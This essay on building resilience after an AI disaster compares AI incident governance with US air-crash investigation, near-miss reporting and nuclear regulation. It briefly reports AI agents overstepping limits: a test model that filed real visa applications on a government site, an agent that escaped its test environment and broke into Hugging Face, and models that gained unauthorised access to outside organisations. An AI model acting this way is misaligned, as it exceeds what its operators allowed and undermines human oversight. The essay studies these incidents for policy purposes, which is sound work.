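# Building resilience after an AI disaster: lessons from aviation accident investigation and nuclear regulation

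## What it means to build resilience after a disaster

In civil aviation and nuclear power, one failure can kill hundreds of people or force everyone in a region to leave. Governments and companies try to keep such failures rare through accident investigation boards, systems for pilots and plant operators to report mistakes, regulators, inspectorates and treaties. They created or rebuilt many of these institutions after a catastrophe. Artificial intelligence has few such institutions. If an AI system caused a disaster, which institutions could make the next one less likely, and would anyone build them?

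### Basic terms

Resilience is the ability of a society or industry to absorb a failure, recover, and change so that the same failure is less likely or less harmful. In November 2026 a network fault spread across 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The government absorbed the fault by holding departures on the ground nationwide, and flights later resumed. According to Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026), the FAA then switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers and paused new installations. Without these changes, the same fault could have come back.

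An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm or breaches a safety limit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one from a test by the AI company Anthropic. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, so the harm was slight, but the model had acted outside the limits its operators had set.

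Official definitions disagree about events like this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act both count only harm that has happened, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also includes "near harm". California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, with one exception for a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), has the broadest definition. It defines a "control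 incident" as any significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not it affects an outsider. The visa applications fit that definition but would hardly qualify under the European one. Counts of AI incidents from different sources are therefore hard to compare.

An AI disaster is an AI incident that causes large loss of life, damage or disruption, comparable to a major air crash or reactor accident. No publicly known event has reached that scale. A hypothetical example is an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) shutting down a region's power grid for a week in winter while pursuing some other goal. Legislators have occasionally set numerical thresholds. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an early version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars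 in damage.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an airliner braking in time to avoid another aircraft that has strayed onto its runway. The federal guidance instead defines a "control near-miss" as an event that almost became a control incident. Under that guidance, the 20 visa applications were a full incident, while someone who counts only serious harm would call them a near miss at most.

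A precursor is an event that has the same causes as a later disaster and might have allowed people to foresee it. Engineers had found hot-gas damage to the rubber seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a failed seal destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. Precursors can be identified with certainty only in hindsight, because beforehand they are recorded among many other anomalies that lead to nothing. This is the main argument for collecting near misses in bulk, since together they can reveal what keeps nearly failing, while an accident, as Hoefer puts it, reveals what failed once.

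### The five jobs of a safety system

A safety system has to report events, investigate them, set binding rules, inspect practice and prepare for emergencies. These jobs require different powers and, to some extent, different temperaments.

Reporting comes first because nobody can learn from an event that stayed secret. Someone who saw or caused the event has to tell an organisation that can compare it with others. AI has made only a weak start on this. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation's accident records but has to rely mainly on news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents then in the database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. It cites critics who complain that press reports seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors had begun recording developers'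 own accounts of what went wrong, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Companies have a reason to withhold these accounts, because a frank report of what failed and when the engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

Safety investigators explain why a reported accident happened to help prevent a recurrence, and they keep this work separate from assigning blame or liability. They gather wreckage, recordings and logs, reconstruct the sequence of events, and ask why each safeguard failed. They then make safety recommendations, which recipients may usually decline. The first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car, an AI case that Richards and colleagues describe, shows how much an investigation can add. Because it was a transport accident, official investigators published detailed reports, and a researcher later identified 24 distinct technical,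 cultural and organisational sources of risk from the published accounts. Most incidents in the database have no such reports.

Recommendations are not binding, so another body must be able to give orders. A regulator is a public body that can set binding rules, license activities and punish breaches. Its strongest tool is usually the licence. For example, an airline may not carry passengers in an aircraft type the regulator has not certified, and a company may not start a reactor without its permission.

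Inspectors check whether people follow the rules in their daily work. They may be the regulator's staff or, in peer inspection, experts from other companies in the same industry. AI developers let in some outsiders, including the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, but Johnson (2026) points out in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies decide the scope, terms and length of these visits. Because the companies can end a visit, these outsiders are in a weaker position than inspectors with a right of entry.

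Emergency preparation is for the times when the other four jobs fail. Nuclear operators rehearse evacuations with local authorities, and airports stage mock crashes. For AI, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build ways to stop agents quickly, run drills, and verify containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. Following this advice is voluntary, and developers are responsible for nearly all of it.

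In the United States the older industries divide the work roughly as follows.

| Job | Civil aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Confidential reports to the space agency NASA; accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Operators' reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Investigating | NTSB | Mostly the NRC; a special commission after the worst accident |
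| Binding rules | FAA | NRC |
| Inspecting | FAA | NRC, and an industry body for peer inspection |
| Emergencies | Airports and airlines, under FAA rules | Operators, with federal and local authorities |

### Why aviation separates investigator and regulator

The two industries differ most over who investigates. In aviation, the NTSB finds the causes of a crash and the FAA decides what to do about them. These roles are separate because the FAA may be one of the causes. It certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, so if it investigated crashes, it would often be investigating its own decisions. A mechanic may also speak more freely to an investigator who cannot revoke a licence. And an investigator who does not have to write the rule can name a hazard without first calculating what it would cost airlines to remove it. The drawback is that the NTSB understands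 the accident best but cannot order the remedy.

In American nuclear power, the NRC licenses reactors, writes the rules, stations inspectors at the plants and sends its own teams when something goes wrong. This arrangement seems to owe more to circumstance than to principle. A reactor stays in one place under one licence for decades, and the regulator's staff already know its equipment and history. They must also know what caused an accident to decide whether the reactor may restart. Severe accidents are so rare that a separate investigation board would have none to investigate in most years. The drawback is that the NRC may have to judge events that its own licensing or inspection helped to cause, a conflict that aviation set out to avoid. Governments have therefore appointed separate commissions after the worst accidents. President Carter appointed one after Three Mile Island in 1979, and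 Japan's parliament set up its own after Fukushima in 2011. Such commissions can be independent, but they disband after they report, leaving nobody responsible for following up.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fall between the two patterns. They are few, like reactor operators, so a regulator could in principle keep staff inside each of them. Yet their incidents in 2026 were frequent enough to keep a permanent investigator busy. Senator Ed Markey's bill for an AI investigations board, which Johnson describes, follows the aviation model. The board would work separately from regulation and enforcement and would not assign legal fault. However, the United States has no federal AI regulator for the board to be separate from. For now, an investigator's independence from the companies matters most, because they largely control the investigation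 of their own incidents.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Serious AI incidents have already occurred. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Some laws, including California's SB 53, require developers to report the gravest events. But no standing federal body has both the task and the power to investigate AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates air crashes. The nearest candidate, the Cyber Safety Review Board, has had no members since January 2025 and, by its own account, never had the power to subpoena witnesses or documents. Hanson reports that two bills to create a successor covering AI have gone to committee,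 and both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January. As partial exceptions, the NTSB can step in when an AI system is driving a vehicle, and prosecutors, consumer-protection officials and congressional committees can demand evidence, though they do so to enforce or write laws.

### Why aviation and nuclear power are the usual comparisons

AI researchers look to aviation because commercial flying became far safer over several decades. Sean McGregor, who created the AI Incident Database, is among those who credit shared accident records with much of the gain. It is hard to say how much the records contributed, because engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same years.

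*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Researchers usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Most of this literature concerns weapons and rivalry between states. Some researchers study the first attempts to control nuclear technology in the 1940s, some adapt Cold War strategy, and others ask whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear safety and checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons.

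Only the fourth group, which is relatively new, deals with domestic safety regulation, where reactors and airliners are the natural models. Papers in this group examine the NRC and FAA as possible blueprints. Some propose adopting "affirmative safety", the nuclear principle that a developer must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, so that the regulator does not have to prove danger. Others look at nuclear liability law, which often directs all claims to the operator, caps them, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. One recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events they will have to report.

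Critics respond that AI and nuclear technology are too different for this comparison. An AI model is software, so it is easier to copy and harder to detect than a large reactor at a known site. AI also changes faster and has uses across the whole economy. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. No event has produced agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

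These objections affect some of the five jobs more than others. The speed of change in AI makes binding rules hard to write. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Representative Eric Burlison asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Copying makes inspection hard, because inspectors cannot count models as they count fuel rods. Neither problem hinders investigation much. If the developer has kept an agent's logs, they may preserve more of the sequence of events than a burnt-out fuselage does.

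Hatz replies to the critics differently, arguing that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ. It can supply concepts and warnings, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is one such warning. The United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Anyone drafting an AI treaty that would lock in one country's lead can learn from that refusal, even if AI does not resemble nuclear technology.

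The reply is more convincing when other industries serve as warnings than when they serve as models, because copying an accident board or a licensing system requires the two industries to be alike in the respects that made the original work. Hatz finds the writers on domestic safety "quite optimistic" that proven frameworks will carry over, but the review included only works that make recommendations for AI, so a scholar who concluded that nothing carries over was unlikely to be included. No review can show how many more aircraft would have crashed in the twentieth century without accident boards, because history can't be rerun without them.

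## How air crashes led to independent accident investigation

Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent in 1974, 48 years after it first told the government to investigate air accidents. During those years, officials at first published their findings but later kept them secret, and Congress created a separate investigation board that lasted two years. Crashes forced several of these changes, but no single crash led to the last two.

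### Secret findings

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce two conflicting jobs. Its new Aeronautics Branch had to encourage commercial flying, but it also had to license pilots and aircraft, enforce safety rules, investigate accidents, and publish their causes. The branch's first head, William MacCracken, first released detailed reports. After the aviation industry objected, he switched to half-yearly statistics that did not explain individual crashes. Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000) traces the dispute that followed.

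Officials made the serious argument that without secrecy, witnesses would hold back because their words could end up in court. Senator Hiram Bingham described a fatal crash that nobody could explain until a friend of the dead pilot admitted in confidence that they had both been drinking before the flight. But the Secretary of Commerce conceded that his department had shown some findings to airlines and withheld them from the families of the dead. In January 1930, after a fatal Central Air Lines crash, company employees destroyed the wreckage with a federal inspection supervisor's permission. The supervisor explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," and said that a wreck lying about had a bad effect.

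In October 1929, Bingham had proposed a bill under which the department could subpoena witnesses and would publish its findings, but nobody could use its reports in a suit for damages. The Senate passed over the bill in 1930, a year with fewer crashes. On 31 March 1931, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard. One was Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame and a national celebrity.

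Three days later the branch broke its silence and suggested that ice had broken a propeller. Five days after that it dropped this explanation, because investigators had found the missing propeller buried beneath its engine. It then suggested that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments and that he had overstrained the wing while pulling out of a dive. Investigators later found defects in the wing's construction, and on 4 May, according to the FAA's *Historical Chronology*, the branch took the aircraft type out of passenger service. Public pressure had ended the secrecy, but it had also led the government to give two premature explanations in just over a week. Congress finally wrote Bingham's bargain into law in June 1934.

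### A separate board that lasted two years

On 6 May 1935 another TWA airliner, flying low in fog, hit the ground in Missouri. Five people died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the branch was now called, mostly blamed the airline, but a congressional inquiry found fault with the bureau's own procedures and navigation aids. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, Congress concluded that the bureau was reluctant to admit its own part in accidents and worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective. The argument for separating investigators from regulators is much the same today.

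The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 therefore created a three-member Air Safety Board, but its independence was limited. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, the new aviation regulator, oversaw the board, approved its rules on accident reporting and received its findings.

President Franklin Roosevelt sent Congress a plan to abolish the Air Safety Board on 11 April 1940, and the plan took effect on 30 June (Eno Center for Transportation, *Reorganization Plan No. IV*). In his *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans* (1940), Roosevelt complained of friction among the board's members and called the board "helpless" to prevent accidents from recurring. Its successor, the Civil Aeronautics Board, would investigate crashes, write safety rules and suspend licences, so that it could quickly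 correct the problems it found.

Pilots and airlines protested. TIME's *Transport Confession* reported that airlines had flown for 15 months without an accident under the old arrangement and had suffered four fatal accidents since the change. This is weak evidence against the change. In one of the four, a United airliner hit a mountain near Salt Lake City in November 1940, killing all ten people aboard. The new board traced the crash to a faulty government radio beam and to four monitoring operators who had failed to notice the fault for hours. The operators were poorly trained, which can hardly have resulted from the loss of an investigation board about four months earlier. The finding also showed that a board with regulatory powers could be frank about the government's mistakes, at least when a different agency had made most of them.

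### From the Grand Canyon to the NTSB

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying by sight in uncrowded airspace, where air traffic controllers did not keep aircraft apart. The FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, when traffic had outgrown the control system. A House subcommittee had opened hearings on federal aviation policy only days before the Grand Canyon collision.

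In May 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended a single independent agency to manage civil and military airspace. Congress first set up a temporary board to modernise the airways. In spring 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August.

The Act created the Federal Aviation Agency, forerunner of today's FAA, and gave it the power to write safety rules. Accident investigation stayed with the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress was mainly trying to fix air traffic control, but it also separated the people who investigated crashes from the people who wrote the rules.

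The NTSB took over investigations in April 1967, as part of a reorganisation that put federal transport agencies into the new Department of Transportation. The board made its own decisions but belonged to the same department as the FAA. In 1974 Congress moved the board out. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" because an accident might expose failings in the department itself.

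| Starting point | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Rockne crash, March 1931 | Subpoena power and protected public reports, June 1934 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cutting crash, May 1935 | Law creating the Air Safety Board, June 1938 | 3 years 2 months |
| Law creating the Air Safety Board, June 1938 | Abolition of the board, June 1940 | 2 years |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 2 years 2 months |
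| Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | NTSB opens, April 1967 | 8 years 7 months |
| NTSB opens, April 1967 | Separation from the department under the 1974 Act, April 1975 | 8 years |

Congress passed a major law within about three years of each of the three disasters. But the lasting independent board came from slower administrative reform, not from any of those laws. The board's independence still depends partly on the president, who nominates its five members for five-year terms. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

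### One investigation from start to finish

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's inquiry took a year and followed the board's usual sequence.

Federal rules require an operator to tell the board immediately about any accident, and about certain serious events in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The board keeps investigators on call at all hours and sends a team led by an investigator-in-charge to major accidents.

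The operator must also preserve the wreckage, recorders and maintenance records until the board takes custody of them. It may move wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public, so the overnight clearance of 1930 would now be illegal. In the Washington case, salvage crews lifted the helicopter from the Potomac River on 6 February.

Flight recorders became compulsory only after two failed attempts. The Civil Aeronautics Board required a simple recorder on some aircraft from 1941 but withdrew the rule in 1944 because airlines could not get parts in wartime. It adopted a second rule in 1947 and withdrew it the day before it was due to take effect, because nobody could supply a reliable device. The rule that lasted dates from August 1957.

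Next, the board brings in outside experts through the party system. Manufacturers, operators and unions supply specialists, who work under the board's direction. The FAA has a right to take part. In the Washington inquiry, the parties included the Army, the airline, and unions representing pilots and controllers. Specialists work in groups on subjects such as engines, air traffic control or human performance, and an NTSB employee leads each group. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not release information about the inquiry without the board's approval.

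The board can expel a party that breaks the rules. In 2011, it expelled American Airlines from the inquiry into one of the airline's jets, which had run off a runway in Wyoming. The board had learned that the airline's technicians downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over.

Each group then writes a factual report, which the parties check for errors. The board puts these reports and the supporting evidence in a public file. In the Washington case, the file ran to more than 19,000 pages, and the board also held a three-day hearing in the summer of 2025. Parties may propose conclusions, but only the board's staff write the analysis and only its members vote on it.

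The board can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. It found that airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. On 7 March 2025, five weeks after the collision, the board made two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route that crossed the approach to one runway, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

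Finally, the members meet in public to vote on the probable cause, which is the board's best explanation of the accident and not a legal verdict. It can include the regulator's failings. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in 2024, the board blamed Boeing's training and oversight and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor. The Washington inquiry ended in early 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer recommendations addressed to the department and must give reasons for any refusal.

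The NTSB issued 1,357 aviation reports in 2025. Its members voted on only seven of them, and staff completed the rest under delegated authority. Six of the 1,357 reports led to new recommendations.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and Annex 13

The NTSB still works under the bargain Congress struck in 1934. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. In return, no part of its report on an accident can be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident.

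That protection covers only the board's analysis and its statement of probable cause. Courts may admit the investigators' factual reports, and lawyers may question investigators about what they saw. A company that gives the board a damaging document may therefore see it used in court. The board also has one role close to punishment, since it hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. It received 284 appeals over aviation licences in 2025. Administrative law judges, who do not investigate accidents, hear these cases first.

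Other countries follow similar principles under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, first adopted in 1951, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, so an American team usually joins when an American-built airliner crashes abroad.

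Annex 13 does not stop prosecutors from opening their own case. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, a French court convicted Continental Airlines and one of its mechanics of involuntary manslaughter, because a metal strip from a Continental aircraft had burst the Concorde's tyre. An appeal court overturned the convictions in 2012. Even with the annex in place, a mechanic who knows of such cases has reason to be careful about what they tell a safety investigator.

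### The weakness of the party system

The board needs the parties because the company that built an aircraft knows it best. The manufacturer can also start correcting a fault as soon as its engineers see the evidence. And because the parties have different interests, they check one another. An airline, for example, has a strong incentive to notice when a manufacturer plays down a design fault. But the same companies may face lawsuits over the accident, and none of the parties represents the passengers.

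The arrangement faced a test on 17 July 1996, when TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The FBI investigated a possible bombing or missile attack until November 1997 and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that vapour in the central fuel tank had exploded, most probably because a short circuit had sent excess voltage into the tank's wiring. Air-conditioning equipment under the tank had warmed the fuel and made the vapour easier to ignite.

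Boeing had studied the heating of this tank in 1980, for the military version of the 747. The board did not receive the study until 1999, nearly three years into the inquiry and two years after it had leased a 747 to measure tank temperatures. Boeing denied deliberately hiding the study. The delay does not seem to have changed the outcome, since the board had identified the danger of flammable vapour by December 1996. Still, the board had relied on Boeing, a party to the investigation, to volunteer the study, because a subpoena is of little use for obtaining a document that investigators do not suspect exists.

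The board had already commissioned a review from RAND, a research institute. The review, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow and colleagues, 1999), found that the parties' exposure to lawsuits could compromise their contribution, and that the board's staff were overworked and undertrained. It recommended keeping the party system but adding experts with no stake in the result, from universities, national laboratories and other government agencies. An AI investigation board would have a similar problem, because few people outside a developer know how it trained a given model or what its internal tests showed.

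### How much credit investigators deserve

Flying has become far safer since the NTSB opened. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold improvement.

Investigation doesn't explain the whole fall in the death rate, because engines, navigation and training were also improving, and airlines began collecting confidential reports of mistakes. The timing doesn't isolate the effect of investigation either, because the death rate kept falling long after 1934, when American investigators gained much the same legal powers they have today.

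Individual improvements are hard to credit to one group. For example, engineers developed the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain, and a long series of crash investigations had shown the need for it. The FAA made it compulsory after a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing 92 people. The investigations gave the engineers and the FAA a stronger case for the device, but without the device the same kind of crash would have kept happening.

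### A board that can only recommend

Roosevelt's 1940 objection also applies to the NTSB, which cannot order anyone to act on its findings. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew landed safely. The board recommended changes to the door's lock and new vents in the cabin floor. The FAA did not order these changes and left the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to arrange door repairs with airlines. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. In December 1996, after the Flight 800 crash, the board recommended reducing flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue its rule until July 2008.

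By the NTSB's count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed across all forms of transport. This figure excludes recommendations that are still open and does not account for delays. In 2025, the board closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptably resolved and eight as not. These are small numbers from a single year, but they suggest that the rate for aviation is lower than the overall rate.

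After the Washington collision, the main dispute was over a technology called ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show nearby traffic to the pilots. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, but it has never required ADS-B In, although the NTSB had long recommended it. NTSB (2026) simulations indicated that an ADS-B In system would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds. The simulations cannot show how the pilots would have responded, but the first warning would have given them nearly a minute to look for the helicopter.

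The Senate's ROTOR Act included an ADS-B In requirement. The House began with a broader bill, the ALERT Act, which the board refused to support in February 2026, partly because it did not fully adopt the board's ADS-B In recommendation. House leaders revised the bill with the board's technical help. In March, the board said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations. The board had no formal power over the legislation, but it had influence because legislators wanted its approval and the victims' families were lobbying for its proposals.

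The House and Senate passed competing bills, then negotiated for months because they could not settle the terms for military aircraft. The helicopter in the collision was on a training flight, but its ADS-B Out had been switched off for security reasons. Investigators found that the equipment would not have worked even if it had been on. Congressional leaders announced a compromise on 7 December 2026. Routine and training flights will no longer qualify for the military's exemption from broadcasting, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for installing ADS-B In.

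Neither chamber had voted on the compromise when its sponsors announced it. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that the sponsors expected to attach it to a large year-end package, probably a government funding bill due for a vote that week. Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026) noted that more than 22 months had passed since the collision and that 47 of the board's 50 recommendations were still open.

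## How pilots and airlines came to report near misses

On 1 December 1974, high winds at Washington National Airport led the crew of TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, to divert to Dulles. The aircraft was 44 miles out when a controller cleared it to approach runway 12. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the altitude his chart gave for a much later stage of the approach. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet elsewhere on the chart, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the clearance let them go lower. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

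Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. They landed safely and realised their mistake only when they looked at the chart again. They reported it through a programme United had started in January 1974, which let pilots report such events anonymously and without risking punishment by the company.

According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), United then contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles, and the airline's representative came away believing that controllers would give the clearance closer to the airport and usually watch the descent on radar. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. It therefore made no recommendation to the FAA and only sent its own crews a notice, which TWA's pilots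 never got, warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

In December 1970 the FAA had told controllers that pilots were misunderstanding approach clearances, but it cancelled the notice six months later. The board listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing factor in the crash. Witnesses told the board that people did not report unsafe events because they feared punishment, and proposed a reporting system that would give immunity to those who came forward.

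### Why NASA runs the system

The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975, but pilots' and controllers' organisations did not trust it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. Many participants also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data.

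The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA could not fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and its researchers were already studying human error in flight, so they wanted the data. The FAA agreed to fund the work, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

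Eisenbraun cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over the reporting programme. The change of operator probably explains much of the increase, but pilots' and controllers' organisations also began urging their members to take part.

### What happens to a report

Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The reporter describes the event in their own words, online or on paper, and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience then screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. Selected reports go into a public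 database.

NASA makes an exception for reports of crimes and accidents, which it passes on with names attached. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department, accident reports to the NTSB, and both to the FAA.

For everything else, federal rules forbid the FAA to use a report to punish anyone. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, for example if a controller sees an aircraft leave its assigned altitude. In that case it may investigate and record a violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

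- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver is a form of safe harbour, a legal promise that reporting an event will not by itself bring a penalty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a related protection for outsiders who test AI models.

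When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can correct it, such as an airport or an FAA office. In the late 1970s, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them to fly at 3,500 feet in an area where they might not clear the terrain. One had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures before anyone died. A similar hazard had led to the crash of Flight 514.

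NASA cannot order a correction. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The airport could have declined, because the markings already met the official standard.

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it opened. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the system contributed to several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

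### The dispute over immunity

The original waiver was broader than today's. If anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA usually waived punishment for everyone involved. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the protection of identities. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

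Pilots' and controllers' organisations replied that the information was valuable enough to tolerate some abuse of the programme. Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the programme, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed.

They compromised that year. The waiver now covered only the person who filed the report, and the FAA could complete its investigation and record a violation. Eisenbraun feared that people with an earlier violation would stop reporting. Some may have, but total reports grew from about 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023. Online filing accounts for some of this growth, and airlines now forward reports from their own programmes. Still, ASRS survived a partial cut in immunity, whereas the FAA's earlier scheme had collapsed after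 losing immunity altogether.

### Why near misses are worth counting

Airline accidents are now so rare that it is hard to tell from one year's total whether flying has become safer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years in which a US airliner was destroyed or someone died, fewer than three a year.

If an airline industry has four accidents one year and two the next, the drop could easily be luck. If the risk did not change and the accidents were independent, each of the six was equally likely to happen in either year. The chance that the second year would have two or fewer is then 22 in 64, or about 34%.

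Now suppose that reports of comparable near misses fall from 400 to 200. If the risk had not changed, we would expect about 300 of the 600 reports in the second year, with a standard deviation of about 12. A count of 200 is about eight standard deviations below that, and the chance of a count that low is less than one in a trillion. Although both counts halved, only the fall in near misses is strong evidence of a real change.

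This calculation assumes that people reported the same share of near misses in both years. If 800 near misses happened each year and people reported half of them in the first year but a quarter in the second, the reports would also fall from 400 to 200, with no gain in safety.

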